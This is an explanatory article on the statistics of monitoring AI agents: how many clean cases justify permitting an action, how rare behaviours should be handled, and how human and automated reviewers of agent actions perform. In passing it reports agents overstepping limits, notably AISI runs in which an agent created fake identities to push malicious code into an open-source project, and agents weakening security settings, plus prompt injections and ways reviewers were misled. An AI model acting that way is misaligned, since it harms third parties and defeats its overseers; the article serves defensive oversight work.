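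Using the upper limit in place of an estimate can be less cautious than it seems. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening test for newborns that gave its first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives. If doctors took the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate, they would put the baby's chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. With a prior based on what experts knew about the test, the chance was 5.3%. Similarly, if a security rule has never raised a false alarm, an operator who assumed the highest false-alarm rate its record allows would underestimate the chance that its first alarm is a real attack.

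### Testing while the evidence arrives

A rule that requires 59 harmless cases in a row can reject an agent that the operator might have accepted. For example, an agent whose refunds are harmful 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of producing 59 harmless ones in a row, so it would fail almost half the time, even if the operator were content with 1%.

Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that controls both kinds of error without fixing the number of cases in advance. The operator chooses an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, then updates a running score after each case. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) presents the test alongside the zero-harm bound as the classical method for choosing between two stated rates.

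Suppose the acceptable rate is 1%, the unacceptable rate is 5%, and the operator wants at most about a 5% chance of error in each direction. After g harmless and h harmful refunds, the score is:

S = g · ln(0.99/0.95) + h · ln(0.01/0.05) ≈ 0.041g − 1.609h

The operator allows refunds when S reaches ln(0.95/0.05), which is 2.94, and rejects them if S falls to −2.94. Between those values, the review continues. If no refund is harmful, S reaches the upper limit after 72 refunds. One harmful refund raises the number of harmless refunds needed to 111, and a second raises it to 150. If both harmful refunds occur among the first eight, S falls below the lower limit and the operator rejects refunds immediately.

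A test with a fixed number of cases and the same two error rates would need 181 refunds and would allow at most four of them to be harmful. Wald's test needs about 110 on average if the true rate of harmful refunds is 1%, and fewer than 100 if it is 5%. Either decision is possible if the true rate is between those two, so the operator should choose two rates with a gap they can tolerate.

Pheo's product instead resets an action's count to zero when a person rejects it. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate would need 392 reviews on average to achieve 59 clean ones in a row, and they treat this as a burden on the reviewers. Unlimited restarts also undermine the guarantee, because the agent will eventually reach 59 even though the threshold was supposed to exclude its failure rate. An agent that fails a quarter of the time reaches the default threshold of ten after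 67 reviews on average.

The 95% confidence applies to a single run of cases whose length the operator chose beforehand. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) notes that when the stopping point depends on the data, the analyst needs confidence sequences, which are limits that stay valid however often someone checks the results. These limits are wider than ordinary intervals, so an operator who wants to keep checking needs more cases.

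*Many Steps into One* (2026) uses sequential testing to decide when a fixed macro should replace a routine that an agent keeps reasoning through. The method tests whether the macro is useful, not whether it is harmful. The paper reports that Wald's test can approve useless macros more often than its stated error rate if the designer estimates the test's two reference rates from a limited number of runs. An operator who took the 1% and 5% from the agent's own early record would have the same problem, so those rates should come from a decision about how much harm is tolerable.

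### When repetitions are not independent

All these formulas treat each case as independent, but ten refunds in one session may follow from the same ticket and the same misunderstanding. If the first is harmless, the others probably are too, so they add little evidence.

Kaur uses a standard correction for such clusters, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of cases in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives an effective sample size. Suppose a reviewer finds 60 refunds harmless, ten in each of six sessions, and the correlation within a session is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 60 refunds provide about as much evidence as 11 independent ones, and the highest harm rate not excluded rises from 4.9% to about 24%. Kaur describes using the effective sample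 size in place of the actual number of cases as a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies between clusters. That model gives an upper limit of about 16% in this example.

With a correlation of 1, the 60 refunds provide only as much evidence as six independent ones, one for each session, and the limit is 39%. Counting distinct sessions means assuming this worst case. It discards some information when the cases within a session differ, but it prevents a retry loop from looking like strong evidence.

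The operator also has to define what counts as one case. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, in which four of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so the share of harmful responses can't be calculated from this figure. Similarly, "five refunds in 500 sessions" gives the share of sessions that contain a refund, but the rate of harm per refund has to be measured separately.

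Separate sessions can also be related. If 50 sessions start from the same prompt template, they mainly show what the agent does with that template. Taneja and Weber found a similar pattern in a public registry of skills, which are packages of instructions for agents. They counted 705 skills that had passed every security check but told agents to take an action that many organisations forbid. One publisher had contributed 506 of them, all with much the same installation step. Taneja and Weber therefore use the number of separate publishers, 135, to measure how widespread the practice is. The corresponding step for an agent is to count distinct users and templates as well as distinct sessions.

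Clustering can also make a regular behaviour more likely to fall short of the threshold. Suppose refunds come in groups of five because they follow faulty deliveries, and a window of 500 sessions contains one group on average. If the groups arrive at random, about 37% of windows contain no refunds, so the chance of missing a threshold of three is 37%, compared with 12% if the refunds arrived independently. Counting distinct sessions doesn't help, since each refund in a group has its own session.

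A hidden shared cause can do more damage when harm requires several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example, adapted here for an agent. Suppose an attack needs two steps, each of which succeeds in 1% of sessions. If the steps are independent, both succeed in one session in 10,000. If the same planted ticket triggers both, both succeed in one in 100. An operator who measured each step separately would record 1% in either case.

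### A log does not show whether an action was harmless

The log of the 500 sessions contains the amount and recipient of each refund, but not whether the customer was entitled to it. If nobody checked, the operator has five refunds, none confirmed harmless, so the rule of three does not apply.

A reviewer can supply the missing labels, but reviewers miss some harmful refunds. If a reviewer recognises a share s of them, the observed harm rate is s times the true rate, so the operator has to divide the upper limit by s. After 59 apparently harmless refunds, the upper limit is about 10% if the reviewer notices half of the harmful ones, compared with 5% if the reviewer notices them all. The limit rises as s falls, and an operator whose log is unreviewed can't rule out any harm rate.

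Labels are also slow to collect for a rare behaviour. If refunds occur in 1% of sessions, an agent needs about 5,900 sessions to produce 59 of them, and about 59,000 to produce 59 labelled ones if a reviewer checks only one refund in ten. *Many Steps into One* derives the same relation for its macros, where the number of uses required is inversely proportional to the share that somebody audits.

Taneja and Weber also note that a reviewer who rejects bad actions before they take effect keeps them out of the record of clean runs. The record therefore shows how well the agent and reviewer perform together, but the operator wants to know how the agent will perform without the reviewer. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work this out from the approval record alone. An operator could let the actions go through and label them afterwards, but would have to accept any harm they caused.

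The conditions under which the operator collected the cases also matter. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the harm rate for a different set, unless there is reason to think the agent behaves similarly on both. If all 299 harmless refunds went to honest customers, the 1% limit applies only to honest customers, and the agent might still pay every fraudster who writes a convincing ticket.

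Even when the limit on an agent's failure rate per action is valid, the risk over many actions can be substantial. Taneja and Weber give the example of an agent that fails 0.5% of the time and takes 1,000 unattended actions. On average, five of those actions fail, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%.

For harm that takes several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four milestones. Evaluators start the agent ten times at each milestone, and it fails all 40 times. They want to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, they can claim this for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can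 claim it for only ten. An agent with persistent memory is closer to the second case, since an attacker could plant part of an instruction one day and the rest the next.

An operator rarely approves just one behaviour. If 100 behaviours each have a harm rate right at the limit and a 5% chance of passing anyway, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. This is the worst case, since most behaviours in a real record will be well below or well above the limit. To keep the overall chance of a wrong approval below 5%, the operator could allow each behaviour a 0.05% chance of passing wrongly. Each behaviour would then need 149 harmless cases, rather than 59, to exclude a 5% harm rate.

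## How long must the agent be watched?

Two weeks of recording can be plenty for an agent that repeats the same few actions, but far too little for one whose behaviour varies. If an agent handles every ticket in one of three ways, a few hundred sessions will probably contain all three. An agent that writes and runs its own code may do something new every day. Ben Naim therefore bases the length of the observation window on how much the agent's prompts vary. He says that the behaviour of an agent with a fixed prompt template and few tools settles within seven days, while that of a code-generating agent may not settle within thirty, but he gives no data for either figure.

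Dang's models had more states for agents with more tools, even though each model was built from 500 traces. Praetor built 450 states for a customer-service agent with 15 tools, 840 for a travel planner with 32 and 1,120 for a research agent with 64. Unless the research agent's sessions are much longer, more of its states will fall below any fixed observation threshold.

An operator can't rely on recording until nothing new appears, because the agent may change first. Hirschberg notes that learning a baseline takes hours or days, while teams change models, prompts and tools weekly or daily. A thirty-day record of an agent that gets a new prompt every week mixes at least four versions. He recommends combining the records of all running copies of an agent, which gives more sessions in the same number of days.

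### Estimating what the record is missing

I. J. Good published a method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. Suppose each tool call belongs to one kind of behaviour, kind i has probability pᵢ on every call, and calls are independent. The chance that kind i is missing after n calls is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected chance that the next call is of an unseen kind is:

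Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The operator doesn't know the probabilities, but can count N₁, the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. Its expected value is:

E[N₁] = Σ n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing this by n gives the chance of an unseen kind after n − 1 calls. With thousands of calls, one more makes almost no difference, so:

chance that the next call is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

You can also get this result intuitively. If you remove one call from the record at random, its kind will be missing from the rest only if that call was the only one of its kind.

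If 40 kinds of call occurred once each in 10,000 calls, the estimated chance that the next call is of an unseen kind is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. In a session of 20 independent calls, the chance of at least one unseen kind is 1 − 0.996²⁰, or about 8%.

Calls within a session are rarely independent, so applying the same reasoning to whole sessions is safer. The operator counts the sessions that contain at least one behaviour found in no other session, then divides by the total number of sessions. Suppose the 10,000 calls made up 500 sessions of 20 calls. If the 40 one-off calls came from 40 different sessions, the estimate is again 8%, but if they all came from ten sessions, it is 2%. A behaviour that the agent repeated eight times in one session also counts as new, because no other session contains it.

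The answer depends on what the operator counts as a behaviour. In the customer-service agent's 500 sessions, the export was the only tool use that appeared in just one session, which gives an estimate of 0.2%. With only one such session, the true figure could be around 1%. If the operator instead counted each email address as a separate behaviour, and every customer had a different address, the estimate would be 100%. An operator can use this calculation to check whether a rule generalises enough before enforcing it.

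A support threshold, θ, increases the share of calls that the rules stop, because they now exclude kinds seen fewer than θ times as well as unseen ones. If we remove one call from the record, its kind falls below the threshold whenever it originally had θ examples or fewer. With N₂ for the number of kinds seen twice, and so on, this gives:

share of future calls stopped ≈ (N₁ + 2N₂ + … + θN_θ) / n

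Suppose the 10,000 calls also included 15 kinds seen twice and ten seen three times. With a threshold of three, the rules would stop (40 + 30 + 30)/10,000, or 1% of calls. The share of 20-call sessions with at least one stopped call would rise from 8% to about 18%. If the agent's work is legitimate, every stopped call is a false block.

### Deciding when to stop recording

Ben Naim suggests stopping when the rate of new behaviour falls below a limit, such as one new "dimension" (a programming interface, system call or network destination) in 24 hours. This rate is sensible to monitor, but whether an agent meets a daily limit depends on how busy it is. If each call has a 0.4% chance of involving a new dimension, an agent that makes 200 calls a day averages 0.8 new dimensions a day and meets the limit. An agent that makes 10,000 calls a day averages 40 and exceeds it, although a typical session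 is equally likely to include something new for both agents.

A single day without a new kind of behaviour is also weak evidence that observation can end. If an agent produces two new kinds a day on average and they arrive independently, it has a 13.5% chance of producing none on a given day. At that rate, an operator who checks daily and stops at the first day without a new kind has a 64% chance of stopping within a week. Ben Naim doesn't say how many days the operator should average over.

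A more direct test is to freeze the rules and run them in alert-only mode on new sessions. If the operator decides beforehand to check 299 sessions and none breaks a rule, the operator can use the zero-failure formula to rule out a violation rate above 1% at 95% confidence. Collecting 299 sessions takes about a month for an agent with ten sessions a day, and just over seven hours for one with 1,000.

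Seven hours may still be too short, because both this test and the Good–Turing estimate assume that future work resembles the recorded work. If customers ask for refunds mainly at the end of the month, a million calls from the first week won't show how the agent handles them. The window therefore needs to span the work's regular cycles and include enough sessions to cover its variety.

### Why the threshold should grow with the window

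Recording for longer while keeping the same threshold turns more of the agent's mistakes into permissions. A mistake that occurs in 0.1% of sessions has about an 88% chance of reaching a threshold of three in 5,000 sessions, compared with 1.4% in 500. Out of 200 such mistakes, about 175 would become permissions after 5,000 sessions, compared with about three after 500.

The operator can avoid this by raising the threshold in proportion, from three in 500 to 30 in 5,000. A refund seen in 1% of sessions would then pass more than 99% of the time, compared with 88% in the shorter window, and a mistake seen in 0.1% of sessions would almost never pass. Equally rare legitimate actions would also fail, so the operator would still need another way to approve them.

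### What happened when researchers used more data

Dang increased Praetor's record from 500 traces to 5,000 and reports that the failure rate on benign tasks fell from 2.0% to 0.2%. This is the most direct evidence that a larger record reduces false blocks. About two-thirds of the calls that Praetor blocked with the smaller record belonged to rare sequences, which a larger record is more likely to contain.

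The improvement from 2.0% to 0.2% is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The 2.0% came from only 100 test traces, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. The paper doesn't give the number of test traces behind the 0.2%, but if that rate is exact, there were at least 500, since one failure in 500 is 0.2%. If Dang again held out a fifth of the traces, there were 1,000 test traces and two failures, with an interval of about 0.02% to 0.7%.

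The effect on security is also unclear. Attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the larger record and 2.2% with the smaller one, but these rates are comparable only if both cover the same three structured workflows, which Dang doesn't specify. In a separate test of attacks that began with three ordinary steps, the success rate across five workflows fell from 0.7% to zero. Dang doesn't report raising the support threshold along with the number of traces. The paper recommends collecting about ten times the original 500 traces before turning on strict blocking.

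AgentGuardian's input templates accepted any text after ten samples and became narrower with more samples. Abaev and colleagues considered testing the rules from smaller samples on the remaining tasks, but judged this impractical because rules that accept everything can't produce a useful false-block rate. They therefore compared only the templates themselves and did not measure how many attacks each set would have stopped.

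After 60 samples per application, AgentGuardian's map of permitted tool sequences still lacked some legitimate workflows, which caused about half of the eight false blocks in 80 test tasks. Abaev and colleagues say they need a broader set of samples to cover these workflows. More data would add sequences to the map but make the input templates narrower.

The difference comes from how each rule uses examples. A list of tools, a map of observed steps and a range from the smallest to the largest value must all include every accepted example, so a new example can only widen them or leave them unchanged. A template has to describe what several examples have in common. If the examples are few and look unrelated, the system may find nothing more specific than "any text". With more examples, it can find separate groups and write a narrower template for each.

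| Form of rule | Effect of adding a legitimate example |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools or values | Unchanged or wider |
| Map of permitted tool sequences | Unchanged or wider |
| Range from smallest to largest value | Unchanged or wider |
| Template based on shared features | Wider or narrower |
| Maximum distance from an average text | Can accept some new texts and reject others it used to accept |
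| Limit at the 95th percentile | Higher or lower |

Praetor's limits on free text depend on an average, so they can shift as the record grows. Dang compared averages from 90% of the customer-service traces with averages from all 400 training traces. The mean difference was 0.12, more than twice Praetor's margin of 0.05. Dang presents this difference as an obstacle for an attacker who has seen most of the record, but it also suggests that 400 traces were too few for these limits to stabilise.

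### When the record comes from different work

More traces help less if they come from different tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal built a benchmark of 3,299 legitimate traces and 2,081 successful attacks for seven agents, then used it to train Agent-Sentry. They tested it on new tasks from the same benchmark and on two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with the same agents, tools and surrounding data. The table shows the share of legitimate runs that each version allowed.

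| Source of training data | Source of test tasks | Trained classifier | Hand-defined checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark | New benchmark | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| New benchmark | Existing benchmarks | 64.4% | 79.1% |
| Existing benchmarks | Existing benchmarks | 69.1% | 87.1% |

In the last row, the classifier also trained on a tenth of the new benchmark, because the existing ones provided only 126 legitimate traces.

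Sequeira and Iqbal give two reasons for the drop when they changed benchmarks. In the new benchmark, users usually included at least one sensitive detail in the request, such as the account to pay. In the existing benchmarks, users wrote requests like "read this file and pay the bill", so the agent took every detail from a file that an attacker could have altered. This looked like an attack to a system trained on requests of the first kind. The existing benchmarks also contained tool sequences absent from the new one.

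The version with hand-defined checks did better after training on about 100 legitimate traces from the existing benchmarks than after training on 3,299 from the new one. Both training sets also included attacks, and some agents had very few legitimate test runs (the shopping agent had 11), so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, an operator who expects users to start phrasing requests differently would probably learn more from a small sample of the new requests than from many more of the old ones.

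Repeated tasks can also make a record look more complete than it is. The new benchmark was built from 757 tasks and 3,734 paraphrases of them. Sequeira and Iqbal kept all versions of a task on the same side of the training–test split, because otherwise the system could have learned a task from one paraphrase and passed the test on another. The Good–Turing estimate needs the same precaution. If five paraphrases of one task lead to the same unusual call, the operator should count that call as seen in one task.

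Testing checks on the traces used to fit them hides how often they block legitimate runs on new tasks. When Sequeira and Iqbal fitted the hand-defined checks to every trace in the new benchmark and tested them on those same traces, the checks allowed 99.8% of legitimate runs, compared with 89.3% when tested on unseen tasks.

Dang recommends recording the agent in a sealed test environment with synthetic prompts, to keep attackers out of the record. But synthetic prompts may be less varied than customers' messages, or phrased differently. In Dang's test, replacing up to half of the test traces with paraphrased versions raised Praetor's benign task failure rate to at most 4.2%. Rewording a known task is a smaller change than introducing a new one, so an operator should still run the rules in alert-only mode on real sessions before letting them block anything.

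### What a short window can miss

An agent can behave well throughout a short trial and still do serious harm fairly often. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 122 runs of a cyber security challenge it had given to AI agents. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to win approval for it.

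If each run has a 10/122 (8.2%) chance of such an action, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent runs is (112/122)²⁰, or about 18%. An operator would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is roughly 4% to 15%, so the chance of seeing none in 20 runs could be from about 4% to 44%.

The test conditions were unusual. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI tested seven models with internet access and with their filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by software developer Simon Willison on his weblog, the activity took place on 25–28 July 2026, and the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The paper refers to two challenges, whereas AISI's summary describes one. These findings don't give a rate for an ordinary customer-service agent.

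The overall rate also hides large differences between models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. An operator watching one of the other five models might have seen no such actions even over a long window, and would have learned little about what would happen after a switch to Mythos 5.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Ordinary observation stops being useful for much rarer behaviours. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that if a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n runs will almost always contain no examples. The observed rate is then zero whether the true probability is one in ten billion or far smaller. Wu and Hilton studied the problem in a simple setting, estimating how often a model's most likely next token is a particular one.

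Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extended this to broader kinds of behaviour. They base their forecasts on the highest elicitation probabilities, where a prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behaviour. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an unwanted export, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If the highest value keeps rising tenfold whenever the number of prompts does, a million prompts would include one with a 1% chance. The operator could predict this without ever seeing an export, but the forecast depends on the assumption that the trend continues.

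This approach needs a way to measure very small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that estimates the probability of individual rare events by adaptively sampling a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The paper suggests using these estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Operators who rent a model through a company's interface usually can't see its activations, so the method is mainly available to developers and those who run their own models.

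Another approach is to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour for a reviewer to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for doing this with behaviours that a text pattern can detect, such as profanity or switching languages. Even for these simple behaviours, no method was both efficient and faithful to what the model would naturally produce. None of the earlier training methods did better than the basic method of sampling the model to collect real examples and then training a copy on them. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions, the basic method requires about a million sessions to find the first example.

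All these forecasts require somebody to name the behaviour in advance. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't, but it gives only the total chance of something new, without distinguishing a harmless variation from an export of customer records.

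## What should happen to behaviours seen only once or twice?

Any threshold above one leaves the customer-service agent's single record export out of the rules, but the operator still has to decide what to do about it. Ben Naim gives three explanations for a behaviour this rare. It may be a legitimate task that seldom comes up, a path that one unusual prompt produced, or the first step of an attack that began while the operator was recording. The count is one in all three cases, so the operator can't use it to tell them apart.

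Somebody has to read the ticket to find out whether the first export was an attack. If it was, a stranger may already have a customer's data, and a rule that blocks future exports won't reveal that. Until somebody has read the ticket, the operator needs a default for whether to allow the next export.

### What each response costs

| Response | If the next export is a proper request | If the next export is an attack |
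|---|---|---|
| Block | The customer gets no data until someone changes the rules | The attack fails |
| Allow | The task succeeds | The attacker gets the record and nobody notices |
| List in a review report | Depends on the default until someone reads the report | Depends on the same default |
| Alert only | The task succeeds and someone reads a needless alert | The record leaves before anyone reads the alert |
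| Ask a person | The task waits for an answer | The attack succeeds if the person approves it |
| Grant a time-limited exception | The task succeeds until the exception expires | The attack succeeds if it comes before then |
| Pass to a second check | The task succeeds unless the check is wrong | The attack fails unless the check is wrong |

Blocking the export does little harm. A customer who wants a copy of their data can usually wait a day, whereas nobody can recall a record once it has left. Alert-only mode would be enough for the late refund, which the agent issued after the summary in two sessions. Praetor's rules already allow the same refund before the summary, so an attacker can use that order instead, and blocking the late refund would mostly inconvenience customers.

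Ben Naim suggests time-limited exceptions for responding to incidents. These suit known work, such as a week when the operator has to send records to departing customers, but are less useful for a behaviour found in a log. If exports occur in one of every 500 sessions and the agent runs ten sessions a day, a one-week exception has only a 13% chance of covering an export.

Asking a person is practical for one rare behaviour, but a record usually contains many. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls, a threshold of three stopped about 1% of future calls. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 sessions a day, with 20 calls in each, would send a person about 200 questions a day.

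### What a review report should contain

Ben Naim proposes listing every behaviour below the threshold in a review report, so that the system doesn't silently drop or permit it. He accepts that no threshold can expose an attack that has produced only one event so far. The detection system therefore continues to monitor the reported behaviours after enforcement begins, and raises an alert if one recurs. He doesn't say whether the system would also block the recurrence. If it only raises an alert, a second export would go through just as the first did.

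The alert may also take a long time to come. If the true rate is one export in 500 sessions, the chance of another in the next 500 is 63%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 1.1%, which puts that chance between about 2.5% and 99.6%. A month without another export is therefore weak evidence that the first was an accident, especially since an attacker who already has the record may have no reason to return.

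Ben Naim doesn't specify the contents of the report. A useful entry for the export might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Export record, directly after reading a ticket |
| Count | 1 call |
| Distinct sessions | 1 of 500, from 1 customer |
| Origin of the arguments | Customer number and delivery address both copied from the ticket; the address differs from the one on the account |
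| Possible harm | Disclosure of personal data, which nobody can reverse |
| Decision | Blocked; support lead to contact the customer at the address on the account and decide within two days |

A reviewer can recognise a retry loop from the count and the number of sessions. Where the arguments came from is more informative here, because an export to the address on the customer's account is probably a data request, while an export to an unfamiliar address needs an explanation. The entry should also link to the ticket so that the reviewer doesn't have to guess.

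The report should include the decision so that the next reviewer doesn't have to start again. Ben Naim recommends an audit log that stores every override with the evidence for it. An entry can also record a decision to wait, if it includes a date and the name of someone responsible.

The 10,000 calls in the earlier example included 40 kinds of behaviour seen once and 15 seen twice, so the report would have 55 entries. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than four and a half hours. AWS's *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that teams that treat every anomaly as equally urgent start to ignore the real problems. It recommends automated investigation for performance anomalies, human review for unusual behaviour, and immediate escalation for anything relevant to security. Under that scheme, the export is escalated to someone today, while an agent that twice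 looked up the same order in an odd sequence can wait for the weekly review.

### A proposed format for the underlying record

A report can include only what the system has recorded. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent events, so that security tools from different vendors can read them. Each event is a structured record with an agent identifier, an environment identifier, a time, a type and a category. The draft's example of a tool call also includes the tool's name, its arguments, how long the call took and whether the system allowed it.

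Every event also carries a cryptographic signature, a sequence number and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the event before it. If someone deletes an event, the sequence has a gap and the hashes no longer match. Detecting deletions matters for rare behaviours because the only evidence of an attack may be one line in a log.

The mandatory fields would not be enough for the review report above. They contain no session identifier, so a reader could count exports but not distinct sessions, and they don't record where an argument came from. An operator who adopted the format would need to add both as optional fields, which the format allows.

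Sharif also proposes a deviation score from 0 to 1 for each event, where 1 is the largest deviation observed during the baseline period. If the unexplained export was the largest deviation in that period, it sets the top of the scale. Part of the score comes from comparing an agent with similar agents. This could help operators judge an event seen once, since an export that appears only once in one operator's log may be routine across 50 similar deployments.

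The draft has no official standing. Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, submitted it in April 2026 as an independent contribution to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Its intended status is informational, so it would not become a standard even if the organisation published it. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one expires on 17 October 2026. Its cover text describes such drafts as works in progress that nobody should use as reference material.

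### When rarity is a bad reason to interrupt

grith's *Behavioural anomaly* documents a filter that once asked users about harmless events simply because they were new. grith supervises an agent's calls to the operating system. Within each session, the filter counts the calls in each category and adds a score to those in rare categories. A category absent from the session so far scores 3, one that makes up less than 2% of calls scores 2, and one below 5% scores 1. The filter returns nothing until it has 200 calls to compare against, and it keeps only the latest 1,000.

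An earlier version scored every category except those on a list of ordinary operations, and the developers had left file links off that list. Installing software packages with npm, a common JavaScript tool, ends with a burst of symbolic links (small files that point to other files). The first link therefore scored 3, and users had to answer a prompt about it.

The prompts also did little to stop attackers. According to grith, the score disappeared by about the seventh link, so an attacker only had to make the harmful link the eighth. Under the current cut-offs, it would take about 11 links for the score to disappear after 200 other calls, or 50 in a full window of 1,000. An attacker who can create harmless links can still reach either number.

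grith's developers reversed the list. The filter now scores only five kinds of action: changes of file ownership, certain changes to the file system, access to another process, operations on namespaces (which isolate processes from each other), and method calls over D-Bus, a messaging system that connects programs on Linux. It still counts reads, writes, links and network calls as part of the baseline, but never scores them. Other filters examine a link's location and target, which are better guides to what it could expose.

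This approach would not have helped with the record export. The filter discards its history at the end of each session, so it can't detect that an export is unusual across 500 sessions. A customer-service session of 20 calls would also never reach the 200-call minimum. An operator could still apply the principle by listing the tools that can cause serious harm and sending only rare uses of those tools for review.

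### How well do people answer the questions?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many permission prompts stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code users reject 3% of its permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because most requests are probably safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. The two products send different requests for approval, so their rates aren't directly comparable. To measure how careful a reviewer is, someone has to insert a request that it should reject.

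Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews commands in a setting called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

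The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers also caught few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, rejecting six of 116, or about 5%. In this study, asking a person to confirm every command the classifier approved would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

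Anthropic sells the product that performed well in this study, and the testers had less reason to read closely because they weren't protecting their own projects. They were also answering prompts in the middle of other work. A security employee has an easier task when reading one entry about a record export with the ticket beside it. The study therefore doesn't show how well a review report would work, but it is a strong reason not to turn that report into hundreds of prompts.

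Weak reviews also make the record's statistics less reliable. When reviewers have accepted 59 refunds as harmless, the upper limit on the harm rate is 5% if they catch every harmful refund, but about 36% if they catch only 13.6% of them.

Prompts can also lead users to create permissions much broader than the action they are approving. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The second choice creates a permission after a single approval. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rules for shell commands, often allowing any command that starts with "python". Since a Python command can run arbitrary code, such a rule permits almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same rule among a sizable minority of Codex users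 inside OpenAI.

### Passing rare actions to an automated reviewer

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can read files, edit one set of folders and run local commands. It requests approval to do anything beyond that, and in Auto-review mode a second agent reviews the request instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The second agent decides on that one action and gives its reasons. An operator could likewise approve the export for one customer without adding exports to the allowlist.

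Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Codex performed 9,280 of them within the sandbox and sent 720 for review. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A person would have answered three questions instead of 720, although the ratio depends on how much the sandbox allows.

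In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone too far on its own, for example by weakening security settings. It also rejected 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers that rate to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the missed cases were not serious. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the reviewer never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox.

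Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. Its classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. People therefore still decide the cases in which the classifier keeps blocking the agent, which are probably the harder ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or it has too little information about the environment.

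Evidence from real use is consistent with the study with testers. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own settings, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

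Neither company's reviewer depends on how often an action has occurred, so this kind of check suits rare behaviours. Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense* describes a detector that flags a tool call only if the call is dangerous and nothing in the trusted messages justifies it. Dangerous calls are those that leak data, widen access or destroy resources. In one example, a user asks about an order and the agent tries to send customer records to an outside address. The detector flags this call but ignores an equally irrelevant one that loads a visual theme, because loading a theme does no harm.

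The detector would look only for actions that leak data, widen access or destroy something, so it would miss other harmful actions, such as a fraudulent refund.

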